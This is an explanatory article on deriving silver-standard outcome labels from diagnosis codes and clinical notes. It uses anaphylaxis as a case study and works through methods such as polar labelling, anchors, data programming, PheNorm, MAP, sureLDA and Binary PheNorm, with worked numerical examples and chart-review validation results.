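# Silver-standard labels in clinical machine learning: deriving outcomes from codes and notes, and judging when automated annotation is good enough

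## What is a silver-standard label, and why is one needed?

A silver-standard label is an automatically produced answer to a yes-or-no question about a patient, such as whether they had a stroke, a return of cancer or a severe allergic reaction. Software derives the answer from the medical record, using diagnosis codes, prescriptions, laboratory results or the wording of clinical notes, and users accept that some labels are wrong. For a gold-standard label, trained reviewers answer the same question more carefully by reading the record and applying written criteria.

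Researchers need many labels to build a clinical prediction model, because the model learns to recognise an outcome from patients whose outcome is already labelled. These labels traditionally come from chart review, the manual reading of records, which is slow and costly. Copying labels from a field in the hospital database would be quick, but for many outcomes the field does not exist or is unreliable.

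### What an electronic health record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) contains codified data and free text. Codified data are stored in separate fields and include diagnosis and procedure codes, prescriptions, laboratory values, vital signs, age and sex. Free text includes progress notes, discharge summaries, pathology reports and messages between patients and clinicians. A computer can count codes directly, but text needs interpretation first.

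Diagnosis codes are a readily available source of outcome labels, but they were not designed for research. American hospitals take them from ICD-10-CM, the national version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. ICD-10-CM has contained 74,879 codes since October 2026, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), points out that medical claims, the bills that providers send to insurers, exist to support payment and may not accurately reflect a patient's disease. Diagnoses on a claim can also change while the insurer processes it. Electronic health record (EHR) data are collected primarily for clinical care, but may also be used for billing and quality audits. *Unsupervised Coverage Sampling*, a study of how to choose charts for review,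 notes that EHRs lack an explicit reason for the encounter, that the running list of a patient's problems is often unreliable, and that the discharge diagnosis may not show why the patient came.

### Why an outcome may have no usable code

Sometimes the classification has no code for the outcome. *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (Revenue Cycle Advisor, 2026) lists 190 new diagnosis codes that took effect in October 2026. They include a code for a history of *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection, and codes meant to make low blood sugar after bariatric surgery easier to track. A researcher studying either one in earlier records has to identify it some other way. Cancer poses a larger problem of the same kind. *Generate Analysis-Ready Data for Real-world Evidence* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) names stage and recurrence as variables that structured codes represent poorly,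 although both are central to a cancer patient's condition. It also cites a study by Bartlett and colleagues, which judged that 187 of 220 randomised trials (85%) could not be replicated from existing health data because the structured data lacked the eligibility criteria, the treatment, the condition treated or the main outcome.

Even when a condition has a code, coders may not use it. Coders in the United States follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the National Center for Health Statistics. Under these rules, they code a coexisting condition at an outpatient visit only if it requires or affects care at that visit. Coders can also miss a condition because of how the physician describes it. *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) describes how they miss sepsis, a life-threatening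 response to infection in which organs begin to fail, when a physician writes "SIRS", a term from an older definition, or documents only the infection. Milder sepsis can also go uncoded when diagnoses that consume more resources take precedence.

An EHR also misses care that the patient received outside its own system or network. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health plan with its own outpatient clinics, contracts its hospital and emergency care to outside providers. It receives the codes for that care through claims but cannot search the notes. In *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing*, Williamson, Cronkite and colleagues (2026) had to discard about 40% of the initial encounters for possible cases there for lack of text, compared with less than 1% at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which runs its own wards and emergency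 department.

The opposite error is a code for a condition the patient never had. In outpatient care, CMS and NCHS rules forbid coding a diagnosis that the clinician has marked "probable", "suspected" or "rule out", so the coder records the symptoms instead. For admitted patients, hospitals may code a diagnosis that is still uncertain at discharge. The same suspected disease can therefore go uncoded in a clinic but be coded as a diagnosis after a hospital stay, and that code may remain even if a later test rules out the disease.

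### Anaphylaxis as an example

Diagnosis codes can be inaccurate even when the classification has a code for the outcome, as it does for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that comes on quickly. Summarising earlier studies, Williamson and colleagues report that diagnosis codes alone have a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of coded events that are real) of 0.38 to 0.72 and a sensitivity (the share of real events that carry a code) of 0.6 to 0.9.

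Researchers have had modest success improving on this by adding or removing codes. Tuttle and Wickner (2020), in *Capturing anaphylaxis through medical records*, found PPVs of 52% to 53% in the literature for codes specific to anaphylactic shock, and 63% to 67.3% when an algorithm also used codes for symptoms and procedures. Walsh, Cutrona and colleagues (2013), in *Validation of anaphylaxis in the Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel*, drew possible cases from eight health plans for the FDA's Mini-Sentinel programme, which monitored drug safety through insurers' data. Physicians confirmed 77 of the 122 with complete charts, a PPV of 63.1%. Keeping only the best-performing codes raised the PPV to 75.0%, but the narrower algorithm identified just 66% of the cases.

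Coded events are often wrong, but how often depends heavily on how strictly a study defines its outcome. In *Improving Identification of Anaphylaxis*, Floyd, Carrell and colleagues (2020) had two physicians judge 239 events with an anaphylaxis code from a Washington State health system, and 154 (64%) met the clinical criteria. Events were usually rejected because the reaction had not involved several organ systems, there was a competing diagnosis, or the symptoms had begun at the wrong time. The PPV fell from 78% in patients under 20 to 57% in those aged 60 and over. Yet at least one physician considered 80 of the 85 rejected events to be serious allergic reactions, and by that looser standard about 98% of the codes were right.

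Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because reviewers who read only the charts with a code for the condition never see the cases that the codes missed. Floyd and colleagues therefore also reviewed 76 of 1,080 hospital and emergency encounters coded as other allergic or drug reactions. They found one case of anaphylaxis, which scales up to about 14 in the whole group. By the same method, the 271 events with an anaphylaxis code from hospital or emergency care include about 178 real cases, and the 186 from outpatient care include about 114. Hospital and emergency codes therefore capture 178 of about 307 cases, or 58%, and adding the outpatient codes raises this to 95%. The 95% estimate is fragile because it depends on a single chart, and its confidence interval runs from 74% to 99%. It also assumes that no anaphylaxis occurred outside the three groups.

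Searches in other settings have found far more missed cases. Campbell, Alpern and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a machine learning algorithm based on administrative claims data*, reviewed 2,191 possible anaphylaxis visits to an emergency department and found that the codes identified 49.1% of the true cases. The codes missed 96% of cases caused by insect venom. *Missed Registration of Disease Codes for Pediatric Anaphylaxis at the Emergency Department* reports that only 23 of 184 confirmed cases (12.5%) in a children's emergency department had an anaphylaxis code. A published sensitivity depends on the hospital, the patients and the search method, so one should be cautious about applying it to another setting.

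### Labels, phenotyping and weak supervision

Phenotyping means deciding from the record which patients have a given condition or outcome. Researchers may use the result to select patients for a study or as a variable in its analysis. To judge a phenotyping method, they compare it with gold-standard labels, which Hou and colleagues define as values that experts curate by manually reviewing the records of selected patients. *Advancing the Use of Longitudinal Electronic Health Records*, a tutorial on chronic disease, says that a disease registry linked to the EHR can sometimes provide these labels too, and recommends having them for at least 100 patients.

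Silver-standard labels stand in for gold ones where reviewers have read nothing. Williamson and colleagues used four, all of them simple counts for each possible episode of anaphylaxis:

- encounters with an anaphylaxis diagnosis code;
- words in the notes beginning with "anaph";
- notes containing a standardised medical concept for anaphylaxis or its treatment;
- words beginning with "anaph" or "epine", the latter to catch epinephrine, the emergency treatment.

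These counts are only proxies for the outcome. For example, a note that says the patient did not have anaphylaxis still adds to the second count. But the counts should tend to be higher in true cases, and a model can learn from that. Training on imperfect, automatically produced labels like these is called weak supervision. The term "silver label" also covers the yes-or-no label that a set of rules or a model assigns to a patient.

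Silver labels have three uses, and a label suitable for one may be unsuitable for another. Training a model is the use that best tolerates labelling errors. Williamson and colleagues trained on 883 episodes at Kaiser Permanente Washington and 1,059 at Vanderbilt that no reviewer had labelled, far more than they had the resources to review. Al-Sultani and colleagues report that Niemantsverdriet and colleagues argued against this use because silver labels may produce poorly trained models, and instead had an 18-member committee of specialists label 375 emergency visits.

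Labels used for testing need to be more accurate. If silver labels serve as the reference standard (the labels against which an annotator or model is scored), the score measures agreement with the silver labels. A model that reproduces their mistakes gets credit for them. This is why Williamson and colleagues used their gold-standard labels, 145 at one site and 254 at the other, only for evaluation.

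The label may also be the outcome in a study, for instance when investigators count cases of anaphylaxis after a vaccine. Its errors then directly affect the result. In vaccine safety surveillance, clinicians traditionally review every suspected case, so a label with high sensitivity and a moderate PPV may be enough. If a study counts the labels without further review, the false positives remain in the count.

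### How to measure a label's accuracy

Comparing automatic labels with a reference standard sorts patients into four groups. True positives (TP) are cases labelled positive and false negatives (FN) are cases labelled negative. True negatives (TN) are non-cases labelled negative and false positives (FP) are non-cases labelled positive. Most of the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
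|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | share of true cases labelled positive |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of true non-cases labelled negative |
| PPV, or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of positive labels that are correct |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | share of negative labels that are correct |
| F1 | 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity) | harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity |
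| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | agreement beyond chance |
| AUC | P(case scores higher) + ½ P(tie) | chance that a random case outscores a random non-case |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) applies to methods that give each patient a score instead of a yes or no. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every case ranks above every non-case. The AUC needs no cut-off, but the other measures require choosing one first. Lowering the cut-off finds more cases but also produces more false positives.

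In the formula for kappa, p_o is the observed proportion of patients on whom two annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each annotator says yes. The two physicians in Floyd and colleagues' study initially agreed on 80% of the events they judged independently. Suppose each had called 64% of the events anaphylaxis. They would then be expected to agree by chance on 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%, of the events, and kappa would be (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or roughly 0.57.

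### Why the PPV depends on how common the outcome is

Sensitivity looks only at true cases and specificity only at non-cases, so neither formula is affected by how many of each there are. The PPV mixes the two groups. With prevalence p, the share of patients who have the outcome,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Take a label with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and apply it to 10,000 patients at three different prevalences.

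| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV | NPV | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,600 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.999 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The label has the same error rates among cases and non-cases in every row, but at 1% prevalence, the 5% of non-cases it wrongly labels as cases outnumber the true positives by more than five to one. As prevalence falls, F1 and kappa fall along with the PPV. Simple accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, rises from 93% to 95%, which makes it a poor guide for rare outcomes.

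High prevalence can also make a weak label look accurate. At Vanderbilt, Williamson and colleagues included only encounters with a code suggesting anaphylaxis, and reviewers confirmed anaphylaxis in 175 of the 254 they examined. The model trained on diagnosis codes there reached a PPV of 0.74 with a specificity of only 0.21. Labeling all 254 encounters as anaphylaxis would have given a PPV of 0.69.

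## How are codes and note text combined into a label?

The simplest silver label comes from counting the diagnosis codes for a condition in each patient's record and applying a cut-off. *Whole genome sequencing analysis of body mass index*, which screens many diseases for links to a genetic variant, defines cases as patients with codes for the disease on at least two separate dates and controls as patients with none, so patients with exactly one code are in neither group. More elaborate methods also use notes, prescriptions and laboratory results. All of these methods work without true labels to learn from, so each has to make assumptions about how the silver labels go wrong.

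### Count thresholds

A sensible cut-off depends on how codes are counted. In *High-throughput Multimodal Automated Phenotyping (MAP) with Application to PheWAS*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2019) counted each code at most once a day to limit the effect of duplicate coding. In *Implementation of an Opioid Use Disorder (OUD) Machine-Learning Phenotype in Real-Time*, Li, Iscoe and colleagues (2025) counted every copy and needed a far higher threshold. They labelled patients positive if the record held more than 250 codes for opioid use disorder, then used these labels to train a model that identifies emergency patients with the disorder who might start treatment with buprenorphine.

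The threshold is this high because clinicians copy old diagnoses into new notes, and the same diagnosis can appear in the problem list, the medical history and the record of each visit, which inflates the counts. Li and colleagues refined the threshold through targeted chart reviews, prioritizing a high PPV.

Very few patients meet such a criterion. The project started with about 3.18 million patients and randomly discarded negatives until ten remained for every positive. That left 21,300 patients, which implies roughly 1,900 positives, or 0.06% of the starting population. By comparison, 1.83% of the population had a prescription for methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone. These drugs have other uses, but the gap suggests that most patients with the disorder had 250 codes or fewer and so counted as negative.

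This contaminates the negative class only slightly, because true cases are rare there too. If 1.8% of the roughly 19,400 sampled negatives had the disorder, about 350 of those labels would be wrong. A more serious concern is that the positives are unusual patients with long, densely documented histories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on high counts may misclassify patients, because counts also depend on how clinicians document and how often patients seek care.

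The rule for flagging patients was more inclusive. It counted a patient as positive if the model predicted the disorder or the record held at least 25 codes. This recovers patients with substantial but less extreme documentation, whom the strict label excludes to keep false positives out of the training data. The emergency department alert also responds to signs from the visit itself, such as naloxone (the antidote to an opioid overdose) given before arrival, so it can catch a patient who has no codes.

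### Polar labelling

With a single cut-off at 250, a patient with 240 codes becomes a negative example. Polar labelling avoids this by leaving the doubtful middle out of the training set. Wagholikar, Estiri and colleagues (2020), in *Polar labeling*, describe the procedure:

1. Count each patient's diagnosis codes for the disease and take log(1 + count), which compresses the long tail of very high counts.
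2. Among patients with at least one code, compute the mean and standard deviation of these logged counts.
3. Set the high cut-off at the mean plus α standard deviations, where the user chooses α. Patients at or above it are silver positives.
4. Label patients at or below a fixed low cut-off of 1.0 as silver negatives. This takes in everyone without a code and, with natural logarithms, patients with a single code.
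5. Randomly thin the negatives so that the balance of positives and negatives resembles that of the whole dataset, then draw a training set of the desired size.

Suppose the logged counts have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and α is 0.5. The high cut-off is then 2.5, which corresponds to 12 codes or more. Patients with 2 to 11 codes are left out of training, although the finished model can still score them.

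The approach relies on very high and very low code counts being reliable, even if the counts in between are not. *Surrogate Aided Unsupervised Recovery of Sparse Signals in Single Index Models* (2017) reports this pattern for rheumatoid arthritis and develops a statistical theory around it. Its method keeps only a small share of patients, those with very high or very low counts, turns each count into a yes-or-no label, and regresses that label on the other features with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

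Raising α makes the positives purer but leaves fewer of them, and makes them less like ordinary patients. Wagholikar and colleagues tried values from −3 to 3 and found that the best lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for most of their six diseases, which puts the high cut-off near the average logged count. They warn that the resulting models may still be insensitive to newly diagnosed patients, who have not had time to accumulate codes.

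Circularity is also a problem. The models' 175 features include the number of times the record shows a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), one of the six diseases. With the middle of the distribution removed, that count alone separates the silver positives from the silver negatives. A model could therefore fit the training labels perfectly by learning the cut-off and ignoring the prescriptions and laboratory results that were meant to improve on it. The study's random forests and penalised logistic regression tend to spread weight across related features, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

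### Anchors

An anchor is a sign that almost never appears unless the patient has the condition, although many patients with the condition lack it. For example, a repeat prescription for long-acting insulin is strong evidence of diabetes, but its absence means little because many people with diabetes take tablets or no medication. The anchor method deals with the circularity by training a model to predict the anchor from everything else in the record.

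This works under two assumptions. Write Y for the true status, A for the anchor and X for the other features. The anchor must never occur in non-cases, and, given Y, it must be independent of X. The second condition means that, among patients with diabetes, those on insulin look no different in the rest of the record from those who are not. Then

P(A = 1 | X) = c × P(Y = 1 | X),

where c is the anchor's sensitivity. The model's estimate of the chance of an insulin prescription is thus a scaled-down estimate of the chance of diabetes. If 25% of patients with diabetes use insulin and the model gives a patient a 15% chance of having an insulin prescription, the chance of diabetes is 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%. One can estimate c without chart review by averaging the predictions over patients who have the anchor, provided that the other features make their diagnosis nearly certain.

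Of the two assumptions, independence is the one to worry about. If the anchor occasionally occurs in non-cases, with probability f, the relation becomes

P(A = 1 | X) = f + (c − f) × P(Y = 1 | X).

The probabilities now need a different correction, but the model still ranks patients in the right order as long as c is larger than f. When independence fails, there is no such simple correction. For example, people with diabetes who take insulin tend to have had the disease longer and to have higher blood sugar and more complications. A model trained with insulin use as the anchor partly learns to recognise advanced diabetes, so it scores patients with mild, well-controlled disease too low. Near-copies of the anchor, such as orders for insulin needles, cause a similar problem if they are kept as features.

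The label of more than 250 opioid codes is as specific as an anchor but clearly violates the independence condition. Patients with that many codes have made many visits, and the model's features are counts of diagnoses, drugs and positive laboratory tests, which also rise with every visit.

An anchor can also come from text. Wagholikar and colleagues describe XPRESS, a system that labels training records by searching the notes for terms related to the disease. The number of records needed with such keyword labels depends on how much label error the training can tolerate.

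### Data programming

Data programming combines several signs of a condition, each weaker than the single sign an anchor method relies on. A researcher writes a set of labelling functions, which are short rules that each return yes or no for a patient, or abstain. For anaphylaxis, one function might return yes if the encounter has an anaphylaxis code and abstain otherwise. Another might return yes if a note mentions an epinephrine injection, and a third might return no if the only symptom in the notes is a rash. A statistical model then estimates how accurate each function is and weights its outputs accordingly.

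It may seem impossible to estimate accuracy without any correct answers, but the rates at which the functions agree contain enough information. Suppose three functions always return an answer, make their errors independently given the true status, and are each equally accurate on cases and non-cases. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be their accuracies, and rescale each one as b = 2a − 1, so that a coin toss has b = 0 and a perfect function has b = 1. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

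2 × (agreement rate of functions 1 and 2) − 1 = b₁ × b₂.

Call this quantity m₁₂, and define m₁₃ and m₂₃ in the same way. Three pairs of functions give three equations for three unknowns, with the solution

b₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃,

and similarly for the others. Say that functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patients, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The m values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so b₁² is 0.64 and b₁ is 0.8, which makes function 1 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for function 2 and 70% for function 3. The equations cannot distinguish a good set of functions from one that is consistently wrong, so one also has to assume that the functions do better than chance.

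The estimated accuracies then turn the votes into a probability. Suppose that cases and non-cases are equally common, and that function 1 returns yes for a patient while the other two return no. Function 1 gives odds of 9 (0.9 / 0.1) in favour, which are divided by 4 for function 2 and by 2.33 for function 3. The resulting odds are 0.96, or a probability of 49%. A simple majority would label the patient negative, whereas here the one strong vote almost balances the two weaker ones. If function 3 abstained, the probability would rise to 69%.

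All of this depends on the functions making independent errors, and in medical records they seldom do. The same clinician writes the note and enters the diagnosis, and a mistaken first impression ends up in both. Suppose functions 2 and 3 share some errors for this reason and agree on 80% of patients instead of 62%, although their accuracies are still 80% and 70%. The method treats the extra agreement as evidence that both are good:

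| Function | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best function now appears to be the worst. For the patient with one yes and two noes, the estimated probability falls to about 2%. With the shared errors taken into account, it should be 68%, because the second no adds little information to the first.

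Researchers can merge functions that draw on the same evidence or include the dependence in the model, but they have to notice the dependence first. It can easily arise. For example, two of Williamson and colleagues' four silver labels for anaphylaxis overlap, because one counts "anaph" words and the other counts both "anaph" and "epine" words. If each count were turned into a labelling function, the two would agree very often whether or not they were right.

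### PheNorm, step by step

Thresholds and labelling functions reduce a count to a yes or no. *Enabling phenotypic big data with PheNorm* (2018) introduced PheNorm, a method that keeps the counts and uses the shape of their distribution to separate cases from non-cases. PheNorm starts with two silver labels: the number of diagnosis codes for the condition and the number of times the notes mention it. Their sum usually serves as a third label.

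Software counts mentions of the disease by matching words in the notes to entries in a medical vocabulary. Liao and colleagues use the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which gives each medical concept an identifier. They count only positive mentions, excluding statements that the patient does not have the disease.

An invented patient illustrates what each step does. The patient has rheumatoid arthritis but visits the clinic mostly for other problems. The record contains only 2 codes for the arthritis, but its 49 notes mention the disease 30 times. It also lists 6 prescriptions for methotrexate, a common treatment for the disease.

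PheNorm replaces each count with log(1 + count). The logarithm gives more weight to an increase from 0 to 10 codes than to one from 100 to 110, because the first is far more informative. The patient's 2 codes become 1.10 and the 30 mentions become 3.43.

**Adjust for the number of notes.** Patients who come often accumulate codes and mentions of everything, whether or not they have the disease. PheNorm therefore subtracts a multiple of the logged number of notes:

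z = log(1 + count) − a × log(1 + notes).

The algorithm tries different values of a and keeps the one for which the distribution of z across all patients looks most like two overlapping bell curves. With a = 0.5, the invented patient has z = −0.86 for codes and 1.48 for mentions. If the patient had the same 2 codes and 30 mentions but 400 notes, the values would drop to −1.90 and 0.44. Other measures of how much care a patient received can replace the number of notes. *Quantitative disease risk scores from EHR with applications to clinical risk stratification* uses the number of different ages at which the patient received codes.

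PheNorm next regresses each adjusted count on all the features, including the count itself, to draw on information from the rest of the record. Left unchanged, each count would perfectly predict itself, so PheNorm first replaces a random share of the values with the average across patients. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (Hong, Nelson and Williamson, 2026) describes replacing values in the count that serves as the target, while *Using binary silver labels in electronic health records-based computable phenotyping algorithms* (Wang, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing values across all the features. Either way, the regression can't rely entirely on the original count and must also give weight to the features that correlate with it.

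Suppose the code count has one companion feature, both are standardized, and their correlation is 0.6. Without corruption, the regression gives the code count a weight of 1 and the companion a weight of 0. If PheNorm corrupts 30% of the code counts, the weights become 0.86 and 0.24. Corrupting all of them would leave the regression with only the companion feature to use, much as the anchor method does by design.

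After fitting the regression, PheNorm applies it to the original, uncorrupted values. For the invented patient, suppose the regression for codes has an intercept of −0.20 and weights of 0.60 for codes, 0.30 for mentions and 0.25 for logged methotrexate prescriptions (log 7, or 1.95). The score is

−0.20 + 0.60 × (−0.86) + 0.30 × 1.48 + 0.25 × 1.95 = 0.22.

The mentions and the drug have raised the code score from −0.86. A second regression, which predicts mentions, has an intercept of 0.10 and weights of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.20. It gives a mention score of 1.24, slightly below the original 1.48 because the low code count lowers it.

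**Fit a two-component normal mixture.** PheNorm then assumes that the scores of all patients come from two bell curves, a lower one for non-cases and a higher one for cases. It estimates their means, their spreads and the share p of patients in the higher curve with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. EM starts from a guess at the two curves, computes each patient's probability of belonging to the higher one, re-estimates the curves using those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the numbers settle. A patient with score t then has the probability

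p × f₁(t) / [p × f₁(t) + (1 − p) × f₀(t)],

where f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the case and non-case curves at t.

Suppose 30% of patients are in the higher curve. For the code scores, let the curves have means of −0.8 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6; for the mention scores, let the means be −0.7 and 1.3 and the standard deviation 0.7. The patient's path through the algorithm is then:

| Step | Codes | Mentions |
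|---|---|---|
| Count in the record | 2 | 30 |
| After taking logarithms | 1.10 | 3.43 |
| After adjusting for 49 notes | −0.86 | 1.48 |
| After the regression | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| Probability from the mixture | 0.53 | 0.95 |

PheNorm averages the probabilities with equal weights, which gives 0.74. (The sum of codes and mentions would go through the same steps to give a third probability, omitted here to keep the arithmetic short.) If the code score had stayed at −0.86, the same mixture would have given a probability of only 1% from codes. This patient could count as a case on the codes alone under the rule of two codes on separate dates. Polar labelling, with the earlier example's cut-offs, would leave the patient out of training.

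Unlike data programming, PheNorm weights its silver labels equally and does not estimate which is best, so two labels with shared errors cannot inflate each other's estimated accuracy. Equal weighting can still count the same evidence twice, and it always does when the sum of codes and mentions is combined with the separate counts.

The weakest assumption is that the higher curve consists of cases. EM finds two groups with different scores, but it does not check whether the groups differ in having the disease. They might be severe and mild cases, or patients of a specialist clinic and everyone else. For a rare condition, most counts are zero, so their distribution is not bell-shaped even after a log transformation. Hong and colleagues say this likely limits PheNorm's performance with rare diseases.

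PheNorm's accuracy also depends on its starting guess for the variance. Hong and colleagues ran one version with an initial variance of 1 and another with one set from the spread of the data. In their most realistic simulation of a rare outcome, the AUC was 0.86 with the fixed value and 0.94 with the value set from the data.

Wagholikar and colleagues (2020) objected that PheNorm was hard to replicate because it had many steps and parameters and no open-source implementation. *PheNorm* (Yu, Castro and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing software as a package for the statistical language R.

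### From a score to a yes or no: MAP

Liao and colleagues designed MAP (multimodal automated phenotyping) for genetic studies that need labels for roughly 1,800 conditions at once. They objected that PheNorm ranked patients without classifying who had the disease. MAP adds a cut-off for that classification and reduces the effect of a badly chosen distribution.

For each of the three silver labels (codes, mentions and their combination), MAP fits two mixtures: a pair of Poisson distributions, which suit whole-number counts, for the raw counts, and a pair of normal distributions for the logged counts. Without chart review, one cannot tell which mixture fits the truth better, so MAP averages all six probabilities. It includes the logged number of notes in each mixture and estimates its effect together with the other parameters, instead of subtracting it beforehand.

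MAP also omits the corrupt-and-regress step, which needs a set of additional features for each disease. Liao and colleagues considered that requirement an obstacle to working at this scale. MAP would therefore not use the invented patient's methotrexate prescriptions.

MAP sets its cut-off at its own estimate of the disease's prevalence, averaged over the six mixtures. If that estimate is 20%, MAP labels every patient with a probability above 0.20 as a case, including one with only a 25% chance of having the disease. A positive label therefore means that the patient is more likely than average to have the disease, though the probability may be well below 50%.

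In their validation, Liao and colleagues applied MAP only to patients with at least one code for the disease and gave everyone else a probability of zero. This filter removes most of the troublesome zero counts, but it also rules out any patient whose disease appears only in the notes, even if it appears there many times.

### Several diseases at once: sureLDA

PheNorm and MAP label each disease separately, although the same evidence can point to several. Methotrexate, for example, treats both rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. SureLDA labels many diseases together and divides such evidence among them. It adapts latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which describes a document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a pattern of words. In sureLDA, the documents are patients, the topics are diseases, and the words are codes, prescriptions and concepts from the notes.

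Ordinary LDA finds the topics that best fit the data, which may not correspond to diseases. SureLDA guides it with probabilities from PheNorm or MAP, which set how strongly each patient is associated with each disease at the start. It also runs a corrupted regression like PheNorm's to give every feature a weight for every disease, and sets negative weights to zero because LDA cannot use evidence against a topic.

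The algorithm then repeatedly assigns each item in a patient's record to a disease. The probability of choosing a disease is proportional to how much of the patient's record already belongs to it, multiplied by how typical the item is of that disease across all patients. Suppose a patient's weighted total, including the starting value, is 12 for rheumatoid arthritis and 2 for psoriasis, and methotrexate makes up 5% of the arthritis topic and 4% of the psoriasis topic. The products are 0.60 and 0.08, so the algorithm assigns the prescription to rheumatoid arthritis with a probability of 88%.

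After many rounds, each patient has a total for each disease. SureLDA fits a two-component normal mixture to the logged totals, adjusting for the amount of care each patient received, and averages the resulting probabilities with those from mixtures fitted to the original silver labels. The method therefore still depends on the assumption that the component with the higher mean contains the cases, and on the quality of the probabilities it starts from.

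### Yes-or-no silver labels: Binary PheNorm

Some of the most useful signs in a record are not counts at all. Wang and colleagues give two examples: a mention of epinephrine, for anaphylaxis, and a blood level of the enzyme lipase above three times the upper limit of normal, for acute pancreatitis. PheNorm cannot handle such labels because its last step needs a distribution with a shape, and a yes-or-no variable has none. All one can observe is the share of patients who are positive:

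P(positive) = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

This is one equation with three unknowns. If 20% of patients are positive, each of the following is a perfect fit:

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share positive | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 92% | 88% | 20% | 46% |

More patients would not help, since they would only make the estimate of the 20% more precise. EM would still return an answer, but the answer would depend on its starting values. In statistical terms, the mixture is not identifiable. Wang and colleagues note that mixtures of several binary variables are not identifiable in general either. The earlier example with three labelling functions avoided this problem only because it assumed that their errors were independent, that they were more accurate than chance, and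 that each was as accurate in cases as in non-cases.

Binary PheNorm, which Wang and colleagues proposed in July 2026, drops the mixture. It also skips the logarithm and the adjustment for notes, which aren't useful for binary values. It keeps the corrupt-and-regress step, with the binary label as the target. If a patient's record doesn't mention epinephrine but otherwise resembles records that do, the patient's score goes up. With several binary labels, the method averages their scores, and a combined version also includes scores from ordinary counts.

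Wang and colleagues use linear regression here, although logistic regression is the usual choice for a yes-or-no target. They found logistic regression less stable when the label was rare or when other features predicted the label too well, which can make the coefficients grow without limit. They also offer a version with a lasso penalty, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Without the penalty, PheNorm failed to converge in 30% of repeated runs on the anaphylaxis data, which has many sparse features.

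Without the mixture, the result is not a probability. A linear regression can return values below 0 or above 1. Truncating these values allows sureLDA to use them as a starting point, but a score of 0.8 still does not mean an 80% chance of disease. The cut-off must also be chosen separately. In their simulations of a rare outcome, Wang and colleagues labelled the top 5% of scores as positive, which fixes the number of positive labels in advance, whatever the true number of cases.

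## How well do these labels match chart review?

A model can be trained on silver labels without chart review, but chart review is needed to check whether the patients it scores highly are real cases. Williamson and colleagues did this check for anaphylaxis models at Kaiser Permanente Washington and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, testing each site's models at both. Models trained on labels from the notes ranked patients very well at Kaiser but hardly better than chance at Vanderbilt. Models trained on diagnosis codes were mediocre at both sites.

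### Anaphylaxis at two health systems

An encounter could enter the study in three ways:

- a hospital or emergency encounter with an anaphylaxis code;
- an outpatient encounter with an anaphylaxis code and, on the same day, a code for a typical symptom or treatment;
- a hospital or emergency encounter coded as an unspecified allergy or drug reaction, with supporting codes on the same day, which might be an undiagnosed case.

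This produced 1,283 encounters at Vanderbilt and 1,028 at Kaiser. Trained reviewers read the records of 254 of the Vanderbilt encounters and 145 of the Kaiser encounters. They noted the symptoms, the organ systems involved, the timing and any likely allergen on a form. A fixed rule then determined whether the event met the clinical criteria.

At each site, PheNorm produced one model per silver label, plus an aggregate that averages the four probabilities. One label counts encounters with an anaphylaxis code, and the other three come from the notes. The models had the following AUCs:

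| Silver label | Kaiser model at Kaiser | Vanderbilt model at Kaiser | Kaiser model at Vanderbilt | Vanderbilt model at Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 0.684 | 0.749 | 0.660 | 0.664 |
| "Anaph" words | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.546 | 0.600 |
| Anaphylaxis concepts | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.511 | 0.571 |
| "Anaph" or "epine" words | 0.931 | 0.921 | 0.553 | 0.598 |
| Aggregate | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.559 | 0.589 |

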